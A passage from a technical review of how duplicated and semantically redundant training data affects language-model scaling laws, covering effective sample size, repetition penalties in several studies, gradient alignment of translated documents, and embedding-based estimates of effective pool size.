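The larger q is, the more weight the formula gives to common items. At q = 0 it counts every distinct item once, just as U counts unique tokens. As q approaches 1, it becomes the exponential of the entropy of the shares, just as perplexity is the exponential of the loss. At q = 2 it equals K_eff. All the counts are equal when every item is equally common, but they can differ widely when some items are much more common than others.

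Suppose one item makes up half of a dataset and 50 others make up 1% each. The distinct count is 51, the entropy-based count is about 14, and K_eff is about 3.9.

A simple learner that Kazdan and colleagues borrow from learning-curve theory helps show which of the three counts a forecaster should use. The learner predicts an item perfectly once it has seen it, so its error after n draws is the total share of the items it has not yet seen, Σw(1 − w)^n. The table compares the learner's error on the example dataset with its error on pools of equally common items, one pool for each count.

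| Pool | Error after 1 draw | After 10 draws | After 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example dataset | 75% | 45% | 18% |
| 3.9 equally common items (K_eff) | 75% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 14 equally common items (entropy) | 93% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 51 equally common items (distinct count) | 98% | 82% | 14% |

K_eff is exact for the first draw, the entropy-based count is close after ten draws, and the distinct count is the best of the three after a hundred. A long training run resembles the last column, because the model sees the common items early and then spends most of its time on the rare ones.

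C4, the web corpus in which Lee and colleagues found a cluster of 250,933 near-duplicates, shows how misleading K_eff can be. That cluster holds only 0.07% of the corpus's 360 million documents, but because the formula squares cluster sizes, it raises the weighted average cluster size to about 176. If near-duplicates had ρ = 1, all of C4 would be worth about 2 million documents. Yet when Lee and colleagues removed the near-duplicates, the model's perplexity barely changed. A likely reason is that a model soon learns to predict a template it has seen thousands of times, after which further copies produce almost no gradient, whereas the formula assumes that every copy adds as much noise as the first.

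The distinct count has its own drawbacks. A developer has to scan the whole corpus to get it, because a sample misses most of the rare items, but can estimate K_eff from the share of matching pairs in a modest sample. The distinct count also weights an item that occurs once the same as one that occurs a thousand times, although a real model may need several examples to learn something. Kazdan and colleagues tested their theory on pools of equally common documents, for which all the counts agree, so their results cannot show which count is best. They do warn that using K_eff can overestimate how often documents have a match when a few items are very common.

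Unequal frequencies also affect whether a forecast needs any correction. If a few items are common and the rest form a long tail of increasingly rare ones, as with words in a language, the simple learner's error falls as a power of the raw count n. A scaling law fitted to raw counts would then already include the effect of the repeats, and it would stay accurate for as long as the tail continued. Kazdan and colleagues use this argument to explain the power law but also replace n with n_eff, so they may be correcting for the same repeats twice. A correction is safer when the pool runs out of new items.

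### Weighting related proteins

Alignments of a protein family contain clusters of very unequal size, because laboratories have sequenced some groups of species far more than others. Biologists usually correct for this by weighting the sequences. For each one, they count the sequences in the alignment, including itself, that are identical to it at more than a chosen share of positions, often 80%, and give it a weight of one over that count. The sum of the weights is the effective number of sequences.

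In the cytochrome c example, the human, chimpanzee and macaque sequences each get a weight of one third and the yeast sequence gets a weight of one, for a total of two. Clustering at 80% also gives two, but the two methods can give different totals. If sequence A is close to B, and B is close to C, but A and C fall below the threshold, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 1.33. A program that links matching pairs would put all three in one cluster and count them as one.

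This weighting amounts to assuming that ρ is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. For values in between, statistical theory gives each member of a cluster of size m a weight of 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), and n_eff is again the sum of the weights. A cluster then contributes at most 1/ρ and cannot lower the value of the rest of the dataset. With ρ = 1, C4's largest cluster would count as one document, and n_eff would equal the number of clusters. K_eff is lower, at about 2 million, because every copy keeps its full weight in the average. The value of a redundant dataset therefore depends partly on whether the developer down-weights the copies, as SoftDedup does for text.

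Phylogenetic statistics, which analyses traits of related species, replaces the threshold with a family tree. Under its simplest model, the correlation between two species is the fraction of their evolutionary history that they share. If a dataset has 100 mammal sequences and 100 yeast sequences, with a correlation of 0.8 between sequences in the same group and none between the groups, the effective sample size for estimating the average of a trait is 2.5. It is still 2.5 with 1,000 sequences in each group. The threshold method would give 2 if all pairs within each group passed the threshold, and 200 if none did.

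The tree's effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed how to turn the trait values of n related species into n − 1 independent differences. The 200 sequences therefore provide 199 independent pieces of evidence about how fast the trait changes, but only 2.5 about its average. A protein language model learns partly which changes a protein tolerates, and close relatives may be much more useful for that than their effective number suggests.

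### What the variance formula leaves out

Kish's formula and its gradient version both describe the variance of an average, and neither accounts for overfitting. As n grows, n_eff rises towards its ceiling and never falls, so by this reasoning extra copies may be useless but cannot do harm. In some experiments, however, loss rises with repetition, which these formulas cannot explain.

The gradient formula also holds the model's parameters fixed, so it leaves out the extra value of a copy that appears after the parameters have changed. That value lasts only until the model has memorized the text.

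Experiments by Kazdan and colleagues suggest that the formula is missing something. With ρ fixed, the damage in the formula depends on the ratio of n to K_eff. But a law based only on such a ratio predicted much too small a loss for the largest model trained on the smallest pool. They attribute the gap to alignment rising with compute. However, they had to use exact copies as stand-ins for semantic duplicates, and exact copies have an alignment of 1 for a model of any size, so memorization seems a better explanation.

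### When dependent data costs little

Learning theorists have studied a milder kind of dependence, in which each data point resembles the ones just before it and the resemblance fades with distance, as with hourly temperatures. The standard method is to divide the sequence into nearly independent blocks and use the number of blocks as the sample size, so n points in blocks of k count as n/k. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) credits this method to a 1994 paper by Bin Yu.

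In *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, Gahtan and Bronstein (2025) study neural networks that predict time series, and point out that effective sample size has no unique definition. One common formula multiplies the number of points by (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between neighbouring points. For a series of 18,000 points with r = 0.8, this formula gives 2,000, while their blocking argument gives about 230.

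The study also measured the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and on new data. At equal raw length, models trained on more strongly dependent series had larger gaps. At equal effective sample size by the correlation formula, some of the strongly dependent series gave smaller gaps than weakly dependent ones. By that formula, a series with r = 0.8 needs nine times as many raw points as an independent one to reach the same effective size, which may be too heavy a discount for predicting the generalization gap.

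For some problems, dependence hardly matters once there is enough data. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) studies models fitted by minimizing squared error. In its basic example, a linear regression with d parameters, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to d/n, with the full n rather than n/k, as it would for independent data. Dependence only increases the amount of data needed before this rate applies. Roughly, the number of blocks must first exceed d.

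The example assumes that each data point has fresh noise, even if the inputs are similar. Ten measurements of a spring have separate errors, which partly cancel, while ten photocopies of one measurement all contain the same error. Ziemann and colleagues describe the full reduction from n to n/k as the worst case, in which every data point appears k times with perfect dependence. Exact duplicates are that case, so the theorem does not rule out the full reduction for them. It gives some reason to expect that ten separately written accounts of the same event are worth more than ten copies of one account, although it concerns squared error, which language models do not minimize.

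### Redundancy as the shape of a spectrum

In *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, Bi and Calhoun (2025) use "redundancy" to mean a property of the features that describe each example, unrelated to how many examples are copies. They analyse kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth functions to data and is mathematically simpler than a neural network.

The features of a dataset vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, together called its spectrum, measure the variation in each direction. Suppose the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−b). Bi and Calhoun show that the error above the unavoidable minimum then falls as n^(−a), where

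a = 2s / (2s + 1/b)

and s measures how smooth the target function is. They call 1/b the redundancy. With s = 0.5, raising b from 1.2 to 5 raises a from 0.55 to 0.83, so the error falls faster as data grows. The paper writes the eigenvalues as i^(−1/b), but its results follow only if they decay as i^(−b). The name is also confusing, because a small b means that many directions carry similar amounts of variation, which most people would call low redundancy.

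Duplicating every document in a corpus doubles n but adds no independent examples, and it leaves the covariance matrix, and therefore b, unchanged. Bi and Calhoun treat dependence between examples separately, by replacing n with an effective sample size, n_eff. They tested this on synthetic series with correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 between neighbouring points. The learning curves had similar slopes and fell onto a single line when plotted against n_eff.

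In those series, n_eff is a fixed fraction of n (67%, 33% and 11%). The constant B in a scaling law can absorb a fixed fraction, just as it absorbs a constant share of copies. When a training run draws on a finite pool, the fraction keeps shrinking as n grows, so the curve flattens and no choice of B can correct for this.

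## How repeated data changes the loss curve

When training repeats the same text, experiments show that loss on new text levels off over the first few passes and then often rises. Effective sample size alone would explain the levelling but not the rise.

The effect on the loss curve depends on how much of the data repeats. A developer with little data may train on the whole corpus several times. A developer with plenty may train on its corpus only once, but some documents will still occur many times because deduplication missed them or the developer repeated them deliberately. In both cases, R is the number of times the model sees an item, so R = 1 means no repetition. Some papers count only the extra passes, R − 1.

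### Repeating a small part of the data

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained language models of up to about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new to the model and 10% came from a small subset that it saw many times. They kept the 10% fixed and varied the subset's size and number of repeats, using, for example, 1% of the training tokens seen 10 times or 0.01% seen 1,000 times.

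Repeating a large subset of the training data a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny subset very many times. The damage was greatest between these extremes. An 800-million-parameter model that saw 0.1% of the tokens 100 times ended with nearly the same loss as a 340-million-parameter model trained without repeats. The team therefore described the damage as an effective loss of parameters.

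"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" uses rough arithmetic to explain why repeating a tenth of the training data can worsen a model's loss on new text. A model of 800 million parameters typically has a loss of about 2.0, a model half that size about 2.2, and memorized text a loss of 0. If the larger model memorizes the repeated text and this uses up half its capacity, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Training minimizes that average, so it can favour memorization even if the loss on new text rises. Repetition does less damage when the repeated subset is too large to memorize or so small that memorizing it takes little capacity. In the paper's experiments, the damage peaked at about the number of repeats where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

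The loss understated some of the damage from repeated data. When 3% of the tokens came from repeats, the loss on ordinary text rose at most as much as it would have if the model had 15% fewer parameters. But on a test of copying a paragraph that recurs in the prompt, some models did as badly as models a third of their size. Repetition also weakened the induction heads, the parts of a network that continue a pattern by copying it. A capability forecast based on loss alone would miss this damage.

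A scaling ladder made up only of small models can miss the damage from repeated data. With a subset seen 122 times, models of up to about 100 million parameters stayed close to the usual power law, but larger ones fell well short of it. According to the team's fit, serious damage starts at about 40 repeats for an 800-million-parameter model and at about 2 for one the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The fit extrapolates over more than two orders of magnitude in model size to reach that second figure. It also assumes 100 billion training tokens for every model, which gave the 800-million-parameter model 125 tokens per parameter, about six times the compute-optimal amount.

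### Repeating the whole corpus

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the entire dataset. They trained more than 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters on C4 and fitted a formula for the "effective data", D′. This is the number of new tokens that would have been as useful as the repeated ones:

D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*)))

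U is the number of unique tokens and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. The formula assumes that each pass over the data is worth slightly less than the one before, by a constant factor. D′ then replaces D in the Chinchilla law.

| Passes (R) | Effective data, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 44 | 15.5 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Four passes over a dataset are equivalent to 93% of the same number of new tokens. Since the scaling law raises the effective amount of data, D′, to a power of only 0.35, that shortfall increases the data term by about 2.5%. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* uses a similar formula to discount parameters when a model is large for its supply of unique data. Together, the two corrections predict that an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens will have a loss about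 0.7% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. The measured difference was 0.5%. Performance on 19 language tasks also did not change significantly up to about four passes, which led to the common rule that data can be used four times with little loss in performance.

Effective sample size underestimates the value of repeated passes. Exact copies have a gradient alignment of 1, so the formula n/(1 + (R − 1)ρ) gives U for any number of passes, the same as for one pass, because it ignores how the parameters change between passes. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also finds that repetition helps in linear regression, where each early pass is worth nearly as much as a pass over new data. This lasts for more passes when the dataset is larger.

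A weakness of the effective-data formula is that D′ never falls, however often the data is repeated. In some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, including one with 44 passes, the loss rose partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated the final loss. With 100 million unique tokens, the loss was higher at 200 passes than at fewer passes, then fell again with more, a pattern called double descent. The team left most such runs out of the fit, arguing that a developer can stop training before the loss rises.

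That advice is sensible for choosing the number of passes, and *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) derives the best stopping time for a simplified model. The advice doesn't help with a page that occurs fifty times in a web crawl, because the developer cannot stop training on that page without ending the run. The rise also occurs outside language. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) describes networks that predict the forces between atoms, trained for 100 passes over 1% of a dataset. Their loss followed a power law in the early passes, then departed from it because of overfitting.

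### A penalty for each extra pass

Lovelace and colleagues set out to model the rise. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, for up to 16 passes. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the one-pass runs first, then used it to predict the longer runs as though every repeated token were new. The real losses were higher than predicted. The gap grew with the number of passes, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest law adds one term to account for it:

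L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

Each extra pass lowers the data term of the loss by the same amount as new text would, but it also adds a penalty equal to a constant, P, times the number of parameters per unique token. P is the only new constant in the formula, and for FineWeb it was 0.023. A fuller version of the formula has four constants, which let the penalty grow faster than the number of extra passes.

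For a model with 250 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens, the table shows each law's data term plus any penalty. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the constants to their own runs. The rest of the loss stays the same.

| Passes (R) | Effective-data law | One-constant penalty | Four-constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
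| 8 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 1.44 | 1.45 |

At four passes, the four-constant penalty and the effective-data law give similar predictions, which is consistent with the earlier finding that four passes do little harm. By 16 passes their predictions differ widely, because the effective-data curve only flattens, while both penalties outweigh the gains from further training.

Among runs with more than one pass over the data, the effective-data law explained 58% of the variation in loss, the one-constant penalty 95% and the four-constant penalty over 99%. The first two have one repetition constant each, so the rise from 58% to 95% comes from the shape of the law, not from extra flexibility. When refitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs, which had up to 64 passes, the three laws explained 84%, 94% and 96% of the variation.

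A scaling law that fits finished runs well may still lead to poor choices for new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore used each law to calculate the best model size and number of passes for a given compute budget, then trained those models. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens.

| Compute (operations) | Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
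| 1 × 10^19 | Effective data and parameters | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 1 × 10^19 | Four-constant penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Four-constant penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The penalty law produced the best model at both compute budgets. With the other two laws, doubling the compute made the model worse. Both laws used the extra compute for a much larger model and more passes over the same data, and each of these changes increases overfitting. Lowering perplexity from 20.44 to 17.73 reduces the loss by 0.14, almost as much as the 0.16 that further scaling could still remove from Chinchilla's loss.

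The advice to use larger models and fewer passes contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended smaller models and more passes in 2023. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants in the 2023 study, which came from a fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the 2023 study's own one-pass runs, and refitting them raised that to 99%. With the refitted constants, the discount on extra parameters nearly vanished and the recommendation reversed, so much of the apparent effect of repetition came from an error in the baseline.

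### How far the penalty carries over

Increasing weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, and increasing it to 3.0 cut P by a factor of 29. Strong weight decay also raises the loss when the data is new, so it helps only when compute is plentiful relative to data. With 250 million unique tokens, a weight decay of 1.0 began to outperform 0.1 at about 3 × 10^18 operations. At 10^19 operations, perplexity was 20.34 with a weight decay of 1.0 and 23.13 with 0.1. The effective-data law, which doesn't account for overfitting, also fits much better with strong weight decay because there is less overfitting, and it explains 95% of the variation among multi-pass runs.

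Changing the corpus mattered much less. P was only 5% lower on FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version of FineWeb. But on Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, which used a different architecture, tokenizer and training settings, P was about an eighth as large. For a model of 146 million parameters with 100 million unique tokens, the best number of passes was about 9 using the FineWeb constants and about 75 using the constants fitted to the older runs. Muennighoff and colleagues had found 59 to be best for such a model. The form of the law seems to transfer between studies, but a forecaster cannot reuse a value of P fitted in another study.

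The simple and fuller versions also give very different penalties at large scale. For a model of 100 billion parameters trained for four passes over 500 billion unique tokens, the FineWeb constants give a penalty of 0.014 in the simple, one-constant version and 0.13 in the fuller, four-constant version. The second penalty is larger than the entire data term at that scale. The largest relevant measurement is the 8.7-billion-parameter run mentioned above, whose loss rose by 0.5%, or roughly 0.01. That is close to the simple version's prediction of 0.014 and well below the fuller version's 0.04, although the training settings differed. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their exponents hold at the scale of the largest models.

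### Repeating a tenth of the tokens

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) returned to the 2022 design with training budgets closer to current practice. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. The main budget was 20 tokens per parameter, and other runs used between 5 and 80. Ten percent of the tokens came from documents that the model saw R times each, with R as high as 20,000. None of the test documents appeared in the training data.

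The loss again peaked at an intermediate R, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than in a run without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. The R at the peak fell as the models grew, from about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model to about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. Training for longer hardly changed this R.

In the paper's own fit, the most damaging amount of repeated data grows slightly slower than compute, although the paper says it grows faster. The size of this worst pool scales as C^0.93, where C is training compute. It does grow faster than the token budget, which scales only as C^0.5 when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. With 100 times the compute, the worst pool would be about 72 times as large and the token budget 10 times as large, so the pool takes up a growing share of the training data.

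This trend can't continue for long, because the worst pool would eventually exceed the 10% of tokens set aside for repeats, and the worst R would fall below 1. The fit to model size reaches that point at about 60 billion parameters, or 5 × 10^23 operations, while the fit to compute reaches it at 5 × 10^28 operations. The second estimate is 100,000 times higher because the fit to compute mixes runs of different lengths, which flattens its slope. Chudnovsky and colleagues describe the trend as a useful heuristic within the range they tested. They ran each combination of settings only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

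### Why a small rise in loss costs so much compute

A 3% rise in loss sounds minor. To convert it into compute, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to their runs without repeats:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

The compute-equivalent loss is the share of training compute that repetition wastes. To find it, we use the loss curve to estimate how much compute a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss. For the largest model, the curve gives a loss of 2.93 without repeats, and the worst repetition raised this to about 3.01. The curve has a floor of 2.365, so the part of the loss above the floor rose from 0.56 to 0.64, or about 14%. Because that part shrinks only as C^(−0.317), making up the difference takes about 1.5 times as much compute. The run with repeats therefore did as well as a run without repeats that used 67% as much compute, which is a compute-equivalent loss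 of 0.33. The worst values for the six model sizes, from smallest to largest, were 0.19, 0.19, 0.21, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.33.

If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the waste would have been about 0.10, their share of the budget. The actual waste was two to three times that, so the models would have performed better without the repeated tokens.

The closer a model's loss is to its floor, the more compute a given rise in loss represents. For Chinchilla, with the refitted constants, a 1% rise in loss is equivalent to losing about half the training compute.

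The same flatness makes the estimate sensitive to the floor. Moving the floor alone by 0.02 changes the largest model's figure from 0.33 to 0.26 or 0.39, depending on the direction. Refitting the curve also changes the exponent, which cancels most of the error, and a refit with a floor of 2.25 still gives about a third. Chudnovsky and colleagues say the smaller models' figures are less certain because those models are closer to the floor. But on their own curve the smaller models are farther from it, and the smallest model's loss without repeats is about 2.4 above it. The headline result comes from the largest model, which is closest to the floor, and six runs are barely enough to locate a floor when fitting three constants. The peak doesn't depend on this conversion, and Chudnovsky and colleagues treat it as the firmer finding.

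### A regression with the same peak

Chudnovsky and colleagues looked for the peak in linear regression to check whether it was specific to large neural networks. Their model predicts a number that depends on many inputs, but it is given only m of them. The hidden inputs also affect each answer, and the fitted model wrongly attributes part of their effect to the m inputs it has. These errors average out over independent examples but not over copies of the same example, because the copies share the same hidden inputs.

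If each of d examples appears R times alongside the unique ones, the expected error on new data is

σ² × [1 + tr(M⁻¹ (C_u + R² C_d) M⁻¹)], with M = C_u + R C_d

Here σ² is the error due to the hidden inputs, C_u and C_d are matrices that summarize the visible inputs of the unique and repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. R copies of an example have the same weight in the fit as R new examples. But the copies all have the same error, so together they contribute R² times as much noise as one example, compared with R times as much for R independent examples.

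The table gives approximate results for a learner with 100 visible inputs and 10,000 training rows, 1,000 of which come from the repeated pool. The second column gives the error above σ², as a percentage of σ². The last column gives the prediction based on the effective sample size if copies have an alignment of 1.

| Repeated pool | Extra error | Predicted from effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
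| 1,000 examples, once each | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 examples, 10 times each | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 10 examples, 100 times each | 3.7% | 11% |
| 1 example, 1,000 times | 2.0% | 101% |

The effective sample size works well at 10 repeats but fails badly at higher counts, because it is calculated as if the noise from copies were spread over everything the learner estimates. In fact, 10 examples can distort at most 10 of the 100 directions in which the learner's coefficients can vary, however often they appear. As repetition increases, the damage therefore rises at first as the copies gain influence, then falls because too few distinct examples remain to do much harm.

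The regression shows that a peak can occur without attention layers or an unusual optimizer. It is less useful for predicting where the peak occurs, because in this approximation the worst pool size grows in proportion to m, while in the language models it grew almost with the square of the number of parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues call the regression an explanatory toy model.

### Whole-corpus and partial repetition

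Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes over the same data did little harm, while Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating 0.1% of the tokens could reduce a model's performance to that of one half its size. These results are compatible because the first concerns 4 repeats and the second 100. A few repeats of a large pool also did little harm when only part of the data was repeated. The amount of text per parameter differs too. The 8.7-billion-parameter model had five unique tokens for every parameter, far too many to memorize in four passes. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' worst case for their largest model, the repeated pool had one token for every 76 parameters.

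At high R, the curves differ because of the new text. When 90% of the tokens are new, the model keeps learning from them, and the copies produce almost no gradient once it has memorized the pool. When the whole corpus repeats, further passes mostly add memorization. Hernandez and colleagues also tested mixtures in between. When 90% of the tokens came from repeats, the loss fell, rose and fell again, and at 50% the rise became a long plateau. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) studies a small specialist corpus repeated within a larger mixture. It fits the training loss as a falling power law and the gap between training and test loss as a rising one. The constants of both depend on the specialist corpus's share of the mixture.

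A law fitted to one kind of repetition can't be applied to the other. The worst repetition raised the loss of Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model by about 0.08. Lovelace and colleagues' one-constant penalty gives an increase of 0.0001 if U counts all the unique tokens in the run and R is the average number of repeats, but about 270 if U counts only the repeated pool. The effective sample size, with an alignment of 1, shrinks the dataset sixteenfold, which would raise the loss by about 0.9 under the refitted Chinchilla law.

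Documents in real corpora repeat different numbers of times. In C4, most clusters of near-duplicates were pairs, and a few had thousands of copies. Two corpora with the same share of duplicate tokens could therefore do quite different amounts of damage, so a forecaster needs to know how many documents occur twice, ten times or a thousand times. Pairs were almost harmless for the models in these experiments, but Chudnovsky and colleagues' fit to model size implies that pairs would become the most damaging kind of repetition at about 30 billion parameters, nearly 90 times the size of the largest model they trained.

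## Why more text is redundant for a larger model

An exact copy of a text is redundant for any model, but an English article and its German translation may teach a small model almost unrelated things. Kazdan and colleagues argue that the two texts teach a capable model nearly the same thing, and that a dataset therefore loses value as the model trained on it grows. They measured the gradients that translations produce, the spacing between documents in a large corpus, and the loss of models trained on limited pools of text.

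### Gradients of translated documents

The team took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, the deduplicated educational web text that Chudnovsky and colleagues also used, and made six altered versions of each. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German by Google's translation service. The other three had about 5% of their characters replaced, about 5% of their words deleted, or every other letter capitalized. For each model, the team computed the gradient of the average loss on the original and each altered version, then the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Pairs of unrelated English documents gave a baseline.

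In small models, a document's gradient was often no closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated English document. Surface features such as language and capitalization dominated the direction of the update. In more capable models, a document's gradient was consistently closer to those of its altered versions, such as translations, than to those of unrelated documents. The same change happened during training, as measured by AUC, the probability that a document's gradient is closer to that of a randomly chosen altered version than to that of a randomly chosen unrelated document. AUC started near chance (0.5) and rose with training. Larger models reached any given AUC in fewer steps.

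Older evidence comes from much larger models. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how much a training text affects a model's response to a query. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) identified the ten English training sequences that most influenced each of two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in a model of 810 million parameters, but their influence grew steadily in models of 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters.

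Neither result measures how large the gradient alignment, ρ, becomes, a number that forecasts require. AUC can approach 1 even when alignment is weak. If translations had a gradient similarity of 0.10 and unrelated documents 0.05, with little scatter, AUC would be almost perfect, but ρ would be only about 0.05 and a translation would be worth nearly as much as a new document. The experiment also compared whole gradients, whereas ρ is calculated after subtracting the part common to all documents.

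High gradient alignment also has a benefit, because a small training step on one document lowers the loss on another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. A larger model gains less from the German article partly because it has already learned some of it from the English one.

### Near-matches in a growing corpus

Larger models usually train on more text, so Kazdan and colleagues also measured how fast near-matches accumulate as a corpus grows. They embedded about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup with EmbeddingGemma-300m, a small model that turns each document into 768 numbers. They drew random subsets of 10,000 to 100 million documents, found the most similar other document in the subset for each one, and recorded the cosine gap (one minus the cosine similarity).

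If N points are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the average gap shrinks as N^(−2/d). With 768 dimensions, ten times as many documents would reduce it by only 0.6%. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so the team fitted the power law to the smaller subsets. The gap followed the fitted line up to about 1 million documents, but above 10 million it shrank much faster. According to the paper's abstract, the gap departs from the line at hundreds of billions of tokens, about the size of the whole corpus. At roughly 1,000 tokens per document, 10 million documents are only about 10 billion tokens, enough to train a model of 500 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

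The team interprets the bend as a sudden increase in semantic collisions, where two documents have the same content. Leftover near-duplicates could produce the same curve. Suppose some of the 190 million documents each have one close copy that deduplication missed. If a random subset contains such a document, the chance that it also contains the copy is 0.5% for a subset of 1 million, 5% for 10 million and 53% for 100 million. These copies would barely affect the average gap in the small subsets but lower it sharply in the largest ones.

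Such copies are real redundancy. According to *CuraWeb*, semantic deduplication of utility-oriented websites raised the number of duplicate documents found from 2.33 million to 3.93 million. But if these copies cause the bend, its position depends on the size of the corpus the team drew its subsets from, and it would be weak evidence of what happens when a developer adds text from new sources.

The embedding model's limited resolution could also bend the curve. Two different lessons on photosynthesis may have almost the same embedding. Once a subset is so dense that most documents have a neighbour on the same narrow subject, the few features that distinguish these neighbours determine how fast the gap shrinks. With ten such features, each tenfold increase in documents would cut the gap by 37%. Resolution matters in the team's data, since shortening the embeddings to 512, 256 or 128 numbers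 made collisions appear sooner in the same documents. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings are imperfect and say better ones would increase confidence in the results.

The choice of corpus probably matters too. *CuraWeb* compared samples of 50 million documents from several corpora and found that FineWeb-Edu had the lowest lexical diversity, with 3.18 million unique n-grams (short word sequences) against 5.13 million for *CuraWeb*'s own corpus. Near-matches might therefore accumulate more slowly in broader web text.

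### Small models that look normal

For the training experiment, the team drew training data at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million unique documents, so the same document could come up repeatedly. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and trained on compute-optimal amounts of text. Reference runs used the same compute and had almost no repeated documents.

The table estimates how often the average document in a pool appears during a run, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and 1,000 tokens per document.

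| Documents in the pool | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 | 69 |
| 1 million | 0.7 | 7 |
| 10 million | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 100 million | 0.007 | 0.07 |

The small models' losses stayed close to the usual scaling law even with small pools. The larger models did increasingly worse than their reference runs, especially with the smallest pool. A developer who fitted a scaling ladder to the small models would therefore have forecast too low a loss for the large ones. Much of this follows from the table. With a pool of 1 million documents, the smallest model is trained on only about 3% of them more than twice, so its loss is of little use for predicting the effect of seven repeats.

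Small experiments can mislead in the same way when developers choose a mixture of data sources. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki et al., 2026) mixed FineWeb with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from high-quality Wikipedia articles, to find the mixture with the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, an experiment with a sixteenth of the full run's tokens misjudged the best share of FineWeb by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the short run, WikiText could make up most of the data without repeating much. Cutting WikiText to a sixteenth as well, so that each article recurred as often as in the full run, reduced the error to 0.10.

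Matching the repeats did not always help, and for the 30-million-parameter model it increased the error from 0.25 to 0.55. Zhou and colleagues also used the same model size in the short and full runs, so their result doesn't show that matching repeats would correct forecasts based on models of different sizes.

### A corrected scaling law

Kazdan and colleagues assume that the fractional increase in loss is a power of ρn/K_eff, where n is the number of documents in the run and K_eff the effective pool size. They approximate n as proportional to C^u and ρ as proportional to C^v, where C is training compute. This gives

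L(C) = L∞(C) × (1 + a × C^β × K_eff^(−γ))

L∞(C) is the loss the same compute would give without repeats, and a, β and γ are fitted constants. The fitted γ was close to 1, so halving the pool roughly doubles the penalty.

Since β = γ(u + v), the pool must grow as C^(u + v) to keep the penalty constant. When parameters and tokens grow together, u is 0.5. If alignment stays constant (v = 0), 100 times the compute then needs a pool 10 times as large. If v were 0.1, the pool would need to be about 16 times as large.

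The number of distinct contents in real data is unknown, so the team estimates K_eff from embeddings. The procedure takes a sample of documents from the training data and computes M, the average similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour. It compares this with m₀, the average in a similar sample without repeats, and m₊, the typical similarity of two documents with the same content. The share of documents that have a match in the sample is then

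q = (M − m₀) / (m₊ − m₀)

For a sample of S documents, the estimated pool size is

K_eff = (S − 1) / (−ln(1 − q))

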